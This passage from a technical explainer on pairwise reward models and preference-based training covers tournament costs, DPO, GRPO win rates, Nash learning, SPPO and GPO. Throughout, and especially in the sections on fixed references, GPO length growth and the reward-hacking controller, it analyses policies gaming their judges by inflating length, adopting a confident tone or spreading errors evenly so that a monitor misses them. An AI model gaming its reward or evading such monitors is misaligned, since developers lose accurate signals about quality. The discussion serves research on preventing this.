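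Fitting scores requires a chain of comparisons linking every answer to every other, because the scores of unconnected groups can't be compared. If an answer wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting score is infinite unless the developer penalizes large scores. The fitted scores are always transitive, so they don't show cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Peng and colleagues rank prompts instead of answers. They estimate a prompt's score by adding up log-odds along a chain of comparisons. The uncertainty also adds up, so they use these estimates only to select a shortlist. They then compare every pair on the shortlist and fit the final scores to those results.

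The simplest sparse method compares every answer with one reference. It takes n comparisons but assumes that an answer's lead over the reference measures its quality. As in the earlier example with a triple sum of 0.7, the ranking can change with the reference. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, cites this dependence on the comparison partner as a reason to score answers individually. The reference should also be close in quality to the candidates. If every answer beats it with probability 0.99, small errors in the judge's output can hide the differences between answers.

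For the 16 answers in the example, the methods compare as follows, without caching and with each pair in one order:

| Method | Forward passes | Tokens read | Steps that must run in sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 16 | 11,200 | 1 | Full ranking |
| Fixed reference answer | 16 | 19,200 | 1 | Full ranking |
| Knockout | 15 | 18,000 | 4 | Winner |
| Sequential run | 15 | 18,000 | 15 | Winner |
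| Four random opponents each | 32 | 38,400 | 1 | Full ranking, after fitting |
| Merge sort | Up to 49 | Up to 58,800 | Up to 26 | Full ranking |
| All pairs | 120 | 144,000 | 1 | Full ranking |

Reading both orders doubles the passes and tokens of every method except the scalar model.

### Best-of-n at equal compute

A tournament may pick better answers only because it uses more compute, so a fair comparison has to give each method the same amount. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) matched the number of model calls. They had language models judge their own solutions, either by grading each one from 1 to 10 or by grading two at a time. The pairwise version first compares each solution with a minimum number of others. It then pairs solutions with similar results so far, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. Large differences in grade count for more than small ones.

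With 64 calls, including those that wrote the solutions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged about 33% on programming tests when solutions were graded separately and 45% when they were graded in pairs. One reason is that the separate grades often tied. On one problem, 12 of 16 solutions got 10 out of 10, and separate grading chose one that was too slow. A scalar reward model would rarely produce such ties. Each pairwise call reads two solutions, so equal numbers of calls don't mean equal compute.

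In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) instead compared methods at equal dollar cost, counting all input and output tokens. They tested grading each solution separately, the V1 method, and their own method, SCORPIO, which repeatedly splits the solutions into random groups of four and grades each group in one call. For the 16 answers in the running example, one round of SCORPIO would take only 8,800 input tokens.

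Each method chose among 128 solutions. On HMMT and a set of puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the better alternative's. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test that Singh and colleagues also used, all three methods peaked at about the same accuracy. The large advantage of pairwise grading on code may therefore depend on counting calls instead of tokens, although the two studies also used different numbers of solutions.

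Researchers also disagree about how to choose pairs. Singh and colleagues report 76.3% on LiveCodeBench with Swiss pairing and 72.5% with random pairing, a difference of five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues argue that random pairing is better at equal cost because close comparisons give less consistent verdicts, although Swiss pairing sometimes leaves fewer systematic errors. Their results are averaged over 20 runs, so they are probably more reliable than a single gap of five problems.

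They also explain why extra compute stops helping. Let p be the probability that the judge ranks an incorrect solution above a correct one. They split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which comes from verdicts that change between runs. If p is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, and averaging many runs can remove nearly all of the error. If p is 0.6, averaging makes the judge more consistently wrong, and the error rises towards 1. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, with enough compute, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. Even SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off, on average, 14.3 points below a perfect judge's.

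A specialized scalar model can be a strong competitor to a tournament with a general-purpose judge. Guan and Du tested an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which scores eight solutions in eight passes. The scalar model beat the knockout with one general question in nine of ten combinations of task and solution-writing model. With five general judgments per match, the knockout beat the scalar model in three combinations, lost in six and tied in one. Their full method, with five different questions, beat the scalar model in all ten, but it takes 70 judge calls per problem (seven matches, five questions and two orders).

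Time spent on judging can also leave less time to generate candidates. *Flash-BoN* (2026) measured this trade-off for diffusion models, which generate images and video. When time was short, comparing all pairs did worse than scoring candidates singly because it left less time to generate them, and it caught up only when more time was available. The paper's method scores every candidate first, then compares only the best ones in pairs. In the running example, scoring all 16 answers and then comparing the top four in both orders would take 11,200 + 14,400 = 25,600 tokens, less than a tenth of the full comparison.

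### When each verdict includes written reasoning

Judges that write an analysis first are much more expensive to run, and prefix caching doesn't reduce the cost of writing. Suppose each verdict comes with 500 tokens of analysis. Buvanesh and colleagues used prices of $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million output tokens for GPT-OSS-20B, a mid-sized open model. For 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, the costs would be:

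| Method | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer once | $0.34 | $0.80 | $1.14 |
| Knockout, one order | $0.54 | $0.75 | $1.29 |
| All pairs, both orders | $8.64 | $12.00 | $20.64 |

The knockout costs 13% more than single scoring if both judges write their reasoning, but a scalar reward model of the same size would cost $0.34 because it writes nothing. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a knockout to choose among eight maths solutions, with a written analysis before each verdict, and reports that accuracy rose with each round.

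*RewardAnything* (2025) notes that some reasoning judges also sample several analyses per comparison, which it considers too slow and expensive for training. It proposes ranking all the candidates in a single call, which avoids rereading them but requires an input limit long enough to fit them all. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares judges that output a score directly with judges that write their reasoning, and finds direct scoring more practical under realistic budgets.

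### Distilling the verdicts into a scalar model

A developer can also pay for pairwise verdicts once and train a scalar model to reproduce them, which is a form of distillation. If the judge gives a probability p that a beats b, averaged over both orders, the loss for the scalar model is:

loss = −p log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(r(a) − r(b)))

This keeps the difference between a confidence of 0.6 and one of 0.99, which a binary label would discard. After training, ranking 16 new answers takes 16 passes.

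*T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian language model, describes training a scalar reward model with 32 billion parameters on the results of knockout tournaments between answers. The training data include the direct verdict from each match and verdicts inferred by transitivity. If A beats B, and B has already beaten C, then A should beat C. With n answers, each round adds n/2 preferences, counting both direct and inferred ones, so a knockout of 16 answers gives 32 preferences from 15 comparisons. However, one wrong verdict in a late round can add several wrong labels.

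The resulting model performed about as well as existing open reward models on a translated version of RewardBench 2, and clearly better on a best-of-n test in Russian. These tests compare it with other scalar models, so they don't measure how much accuracy the distillation lost. Some loss is unavoidable if the judge's preferences contain a cyclic part. In the example with a triple sum of 0.7, distillation would preserve the order of the answers but change the probabilities. A small scalar model may also lose more accuracy than a large one from not seeing both answers.

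Language models that write out their reasoning can also learn from pairs and then score answers one at a time, as in *PaTaRM* (2025). For large n and for filtering large datasets, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends judges that score one answer at a time, because the scores take little compute and can be reused.

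## How comparisons are used to train a policy

A ranking is enough to pick the best of several samples, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the policy writes. A pairwise model only compares two answers, so developers have to convert its output into a reward for each answer or work around the lack of one. They can train directly on labelled pairs, compare every answer with a fixed reference, average each answer's comparisons with other samples for the same prompt, or set up training as a game between two policies.

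### Training directly on labelled pairs

A pairwise model can label one of two sampled answers as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, then trains the policy on the pair without computing a reward. Its loss is:

loss = −log σ(η [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and rejected answers, π₀ is the starting model, and η again sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to that model. Suppose η is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The bracket equals 5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start.

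The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with η log(π/π₀) in place of a score, where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the reference policy and η is a scaling constant. DPO therefore can't fit a cycle of labels, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, any better than a scalar reward model can. It also loses the pairwise model's confidence, because each label records only which answer won.

An early example is the version of Mistral 7B that Snorkel AI released in January 2024. Snorkel sampled several answers to each prompt, ranked them with PairRM, ran DPO on the best and worst, and repeated the process with the updated model.

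### Comparing with a fixed reference answer

A pairwise reward model can be used to train a policy by comparing each new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The reward is the model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better than the reference. If the policy's answers are initially about as good as the references, the average reward starts near 0.5 and rises as the policy improves.

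When the reward is the probability that an answer beats the reference, it barely changes once the policy is well ahead. Two answers with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 differ by only 0.01 in reward, although their log-odds differ by 0.70. Using the log-odds as the reward preserves the larger difference, but when the probability is near 0 or 1, a small error in it produces a large error in the log-odds.

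A policy trained against a fixed reference answer learns to beat that reference in particular. If preferences between answers form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the policy can learn to beat the reference but lose to other answers. Even without a cycle, a fixed reference encourages reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of writing better answers. For example, if the judge overrates a confident tone whenever the other answer is cautious, a cautious reference gives every confident answer an undeserved bonus.

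### Win rates within a group

Many training methods sample several answers to each prompt anyway, so a developer can compare these with each other. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.8, a beats c with probability 0.7, and b beats c with probability 0.6. The win rates are:

- a: (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75
- b: (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.40
- c: (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35

The usual algorithm for such groups is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward an average answer would get. GRPO replaces this network with the group's own average, as *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) explains, and computes an advantage for each answer:

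advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In the example, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.178, so the advantages are 1.40 for a, −0.56 for b and −0.84 for c.

With an antisymmetric judge, the mean win rate is 0.5 for every group, because each pair of answers adds p to one answer's total and 1 − p to the other's, which sum to 1. If answers a, b and c all improved by the same large amount, their win rates wouldn't change.

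Pairwise comparisons don't detect an improvement shared by all the answers to a prompt. This does little harm to GRPO, because its gradient for each prompt depends only on how the answers differ. With three answers, a scalar reward model might raise every score by 5 after such an improvement, but the group mean would also rise by 5, leaving the advantages unchanged.

The constant mean reward matters more for monitoring training than for the gradient. A developer can't use it to see whether training is working, decide when to stop, or find the prompts on which the policy does badly. These tasks need a separate evaluation, such as comparing the policy's answers with a fixed set of old ones.

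Win rates can also change the policy when every answer in the group is bad. A correctness reward is 0 for both of the wrong Singapore times, so the policy doesn't change. With win rates, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny preference between the two answers into a large advantage.

When win rates are combined with other rewards, their relative weight can shift during training. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.05 from the reward of every answer over a certain length. Early in training, when win rates range from 0.2 to 0.8, this hardly affects the ranking. Later, the policy's answers may be so similar that their win rates all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, and the penalty then outweighs any difference in win rate. Standardising the win rates before subtracting the penalty would keep its relative weight steadier.

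### Group win rates in practice

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested group comparisons on long research reports. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with web search, wrote eight reports per prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family judged them against a list of criteria for that prompt. Depending on the run, the judge scored each report alone, compared all 28 pairs, or ran knockout tournaments and counted the wins.

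These are the scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports, on which the untrained policy scored 32.13:

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores, average of five methods | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| Single scores, best of the five | 42.79 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Three knockouts per group | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts per group | 46.33 | 55.04 |

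Comparing all pairs clearly beat single scores after one epoch, but the best single-score method, GDPO, had caught up after two. GDPO standardises the scores for each criterion separately before adding them up, so the way the other methods combined their scores may partly explain why single scores did worse after one epoch.

The knockout results are harder to trust. Three knockouts did better than four after one epoch and much worse after two, and there is no obvious reason for the reversal. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of five or six points between settings could be chance. The same 72-billion-parameter model also judged the final reports, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors would have scored well in both training and the final evaluation.

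Training took 88.59 hours with all pairs and 11.48 hours with single scores. The number of judge calls explains only part of the difference. One knockout takes seven calls per prompt, fewer than the eight for single scores, yet the run with one knockout per group took 59.65 hours. The judge has to process two long reports for each comparison, and each round of a knockout can't start until the previous one finishes.

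Yang and colleagues point out that a tournament reward can't show whether training has converged, because the opponents change along with the policy. They used the training rewards only to check that the calculation was working and relied on the benchmark for everything else.

Some developers go back to scoring answers individually because comparing pairs takes extra time. *IRPM* trains a judge on pairs but has it score one answer at a time, with the stated aim of using less compute during reinforcement learning than pairwise judges do.

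### Training as a game between two policies

Munos and colleagues give up the reward and define the goal in terms of preferences alone. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that an answer from policy π beats an answer from policy π′, averaged over prompts and answers. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π beats π′) over all policies π′

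This describes a game in which one player picks π and the other picks π′. Antisymmetry makes the second player's payoff 1 minus the first player's, so one player can gain only what the other loses. A theorem by von Neumann guarantees a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The game is the same from both sides, so both players can use the same policy in equilibrium, and each wins half the time.

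Antisymmetry also lets developers train one network against versions of itself. Without antisymmetry, they might have to train a separate network for each player, and the two might converge to different policies. The policy could also raise its payoff by exploiting position bias, as in the earlier example where the two payoffs added up to 1.25.

In practice, Munos and colleagues also penalise each policy for moving away from the starting model π₀. The equilibrium then satisfies:

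π*(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(P(a beats π*)/η)

This is the formula for ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty, except that the reward is the answer's win rate against the trained policy. If η is 0.1, the ratio of final to starting probability is about 2.7 times as large for an answer with a win rate of 0.6 as for one with a win rate of 0.5.

### Choosing the opponent

At each training step, the current policy writes one answer, y, and an opponent writes another, y′. The effective reward for y is:

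P(y beats y′) − ½ − η log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The ½ is the probability that an answer beats itself. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, so this method doesn't need a second network to predict rewards either. In the experiments, η was 0.008. If y beats y′ with probability 0.7, the comparison contributes 0.2, and the penalty cancels this once the policy has made y about e²⁵ times as likely as it was at the start. A 50-token summary reaches that ratio if each of its tokens becomes about 1.65 times as likely.

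If the opponent is always the starting model, the method has the weakness of a fixed reference. If it is a copy of the current policy (self-play), the policy can go round in circles, switching from rock to paper to scissors as each becomes the best reply to the last. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, uses a mixture of the two:

opponent(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−m) · π₀(y)^m

The mixing weight m ranges from 0 (self-play) to 1 (the starting model). The developer can sample from the mixture by combining the two models' token probabilities, so there is no need to store older versions of the policy.

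Munos and colleagues prove that the policy itself converges to the equilibrium in a simplified version where each answer has its own adjustable probability. Many older methods guarantee this only for an average of all past policies, which would be awkward to store for a large language model. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and even in the simplified setting its guarantee is weak at the values used in the experiment. With η at 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the trained policy is about 12.5, where 0 would mean the two were identical.

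### Three groups of raters

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from a scalar reward with three groups of raters and three answers. Each group cares about one comparison and is indifferent about the rest:

| Share of raters | Preference |
|---|---|
| 30% | B over A |
| 35% | A over C |
| 35% | C over B |

(These shares are one case of the paper's formula.) B beats A with probability 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. Similarly, A beats C and C beats B with probability 0.675 each, so the preferences form a cycle.

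The equilibrium policy writes A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. Against this mixture, A wins with probability 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.675 = 0.5. B and C also win with probability 0.5, so no opponent can win more than half the time on average.

A Bradley-Terry model would rank A first, because its average win rate against the other two is 0.5125, compared with 0.50 for C and 0.4875 for B. A policy that maximised the model's score would always write A. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third of the raters, B would rank first and the policy would always write B instead, whereas the equilibrium would barely change.

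The contrast would be smaller in practice, because developers normally train with a penalty. The best-fitting scores for A and B differ by only about 0.07, so with η at 1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on those scores would write A 1.07 times as often as B. The policy would become nearly deterministic only if the penalty were very weak.

Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. It is also less arbitrary than picking one answer because of a small difference in group sizes. But a random mixture doesn't match answers to people, so a rater who prefers B to A still gets A 35% of the time. Matching them would require information about the user in the prompt. Each group's preferences, taken separately, contain no cycle.

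### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested their methods in 2023 and 2024 on summaries of posts from the website Reddit. They trained a pairwise model and a scalar reward model, both with 3 billion parameters, on about 93,000 human comparisons. The pairwise model was slightly more accurate on test data, at 78% against 76%. They then trained smaller policies for 10,000 steps with each method and asked a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge the results. Each win rate comes from 2,000 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 2 points:

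| Policy | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the scalar reward | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Trained only against the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Nash-MD did best when the starting model's share, m, was small, beating RLHF about 60% of the time. At m = 0.25 its lead was within the margin of error, and at m = 0.75 it beat RLHF only 28% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that either approach is superior, because the two kinds of policy learned from different judges and the settings were not thoroughly tuned.

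The policy trained only against the starting model did badly against other opponents. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", in which the policy overfits to the judge's behavior against that one opponent. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. Against the starting model, which was the training objective, this policy scored 0.933, while Nash-MD scored 0.986. A policy that had exploited the judge should have scored highest on this measure. It may have learned less, because once nearly every answer beats a weak opponent, the comparisons give little information about which answers are better.

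Self-play gives better evidence of overfitting. It beat RLHF 74% of the time as measured by the training objective, but only 49% of the time as judged by PaLM 2. Some of the gap may come from the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which only the first figure includes. The rest suggests that much of self-play's gain was specific to the judge it trained on.

### Later Nash methods

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) lists several successors to Nash-MD, including IPO-MD, INPO, MPO, MTPO and EGPO. These mostly improve the algorithm, for example by making it converge faster, and all still optimise the average win probability.

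An average win probability doesn't show how the losses are distributed. Suppose one answer beats each of the opponent's possible answers with probability 0.6, while another beats two thirds of them with probability 0.9 and always loses to the rest. Both have an average of 0.6. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to the bad cases. One such measure is the average over the worst third of the opponent's answers, which is 0.6 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

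A nonlinear measure of the payoffs could break the symmetry that lets developers train a single policy. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the symmetry still holds if adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the measure. They report that their policies became safer with no statistically significant drop in average win rate.

The main version of the method considers risk only over the opponent's answers, so it doesn't address disagreement between raters. If 60% of raters love an answer and 40% hate it, the pairwise model outputs 0.6 before the method applies the risk measure. A fuller version includes risk over groups of raters but needs a judge that can predict each group's preferences separately.

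Win probabilities also don't reflect how bad a losing answer is. Suppose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and one policy's answers always score 0. A second policy's answers score 1 nine times out of ten and a disastrous −20 one time in ten. The second policy wins about 66% of comparisons, although its average score is −1.1. A scalar reward would favor the first policy, and most people would also prefer it for a medical question.

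### SPPO and General Preference Optimization

SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), which Yue Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, bases the game on group win rates. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, SPPO samples K answers to each prompt from the current policy and estimates each answer's win rate by averaging its comparisons with the sampled answers. The estimate is noisy when K is small because these samples have to represent the policy's whole range of answers.

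SPPO then fits the policy to the win rates by regression. The target change in each answer's log-probability is proportional to its win rate minus about 0.5. With a proportionality constant of 1, the win rates of 0.75, 0.40 and 0.35 from the earlier example would make a about 28% more likely, b 10% less likely and c 14% less likely. DPO uses only the label for which answer won, whereas SPPO raises an answer's probability more when its win rate is higher.

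Zhang and colleagues' method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), averages log-odds instead of probabilities. With a Bradley-Terry model, the average is the answer's score minus the group's mean score.

With a General Preference Model, averaging discards cyclic preferences within the group. In the earlier example with a triple sum of 0.7, the averages are 0.47 for a, −0.10 for b and −0.37 for c, counting each answer's tie with itself as zero. The gaps between these averages are exactly the part of the preferences that scalar scores can represent. Cycles can therefore affect GPO only as the policy changes and new opponents enter the group.

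Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with both methods and both kinds of reward model, and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. These are the results after three rounds:

| Method and size of reward model | Reward model | Raw win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 42.12 | 40.01 | 2,136 |
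| | General Preference | 45.61 | 36.06 | 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 40.92 | 42.55 | 1,948 |
| | General Preference | 41.64 | 39.45 | 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 44.20 | 42.21 | 2,151 |
| | General Preference | 48.25 | 37.74 | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 38.56 | 40.37 | 1,969 |
| | General Preference | 41.54 | 38.98 | 3,249 |

(The paper gives the lengths in tokens, but AlpacaEval normally counts characters.)

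Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rates, which were higher with the General Preference Model in all 12 comparisons across the three rounds. But policies trained with it also wrote longer answers in all 12, and their length-corrected win rates were lower in 10. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the length-corrected rates were lower in 8.

The most extreme case is GPO with the 8-billion-parameter General Preference Model. Between the second and third rounds, the average answer length grew by about half, from 2,115 to 3,249, while the raw win rate fell from 42.80% to 41.54%. The win rate fell even though the judge tends to favor long answers, so the policy was probably exploiting its reward model, despite that model having beaten Bradley-Terry on RewardBench.

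### Keeping the dimensions separate

Umer and colleagues argue that the vectors help only if training doesn't collapse them into one number too early. Their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning, uses a General Preference Model with three pairs of numbers per answer, and they call each pair a dimension. For each dimension, the method averages an answer's scores against the seven other samples and standardises the results within the group. It then adds the three standardised values, weighted by the model's scale gate, and passes the total to GRPO as the advantage.

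Suppose that one dimension mostly reflects length and another accuracy, and that three answers have these averages:

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Plain sum | Sum after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| b | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.52 |
| c | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.71 |

The plain sum favors a because the differences in length are much larger. Standardizing gives both dimensions the same spread, and b then scores higher. But it also magnifies any dimension in which the answers hardly differ and most of the variation is noise.

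A separate controller monitors training for reward hacking. It tracks each dimension's share of the variation between answers, on the theory that a policy exploiting one dimension will concentrate the variation there. If the shares move too far from their starting values, the controller lowers the weight of the dimension whose share has grown and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

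When both started from the same Llama 3 model, the method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward. Its raw win rate was also higher (48.33% compared with 40.51%), and its answers were shorter on average (1,600 compared with 1,893). Judging takes about as much compute as with a scalar reward model.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Umer and colleagues report results from the third epoch, when GRPO with the scalar reward had already peaked and was declining, so a developer who kept the best checkpoint would have seen a smaller gap. Their figures for SPPO and GPO are the same as those in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Umer and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens in training, which may help explain why their model's answers are so much shorter than GPO's.

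A cleaner test is to reduce the General Preference Model to one dimension and keep the rest of the method the same. The length-corrected win rate then drops to 44.21%, so most of the gain seems to come from having several dimensions. Standardising all the dimensions together lowers that win rate by about 4 points and makes the answers longer again. All these results come from one starting policy and one preference dataset, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

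Umer and colleagues also prove that if a scalar reward favors a policy that exploits a single dimension, their advantage can still favor a balanced one. A scalar reward that weighted the dimensions better would not favor the exploiting policy, and their method also has to add its dimensions up to a single number before it updates the policy.

The vectors don't prevent reward hacking by themselves. Without the controller, the length-corrected win rate with the 8-billion-parameter reward model was 3.67 points lower after three epochs and 8.65 points lower after five. Umer and colleagues compare this decline to the one with the scalar reward. With the controller, performance stayed within about half a point of its peak. But the controller can detect only changes in the balance between dimensions. If the reward model overrates confident mistakes equally in all three dimensions, a policy could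 learn to make more of them without changing that balance.
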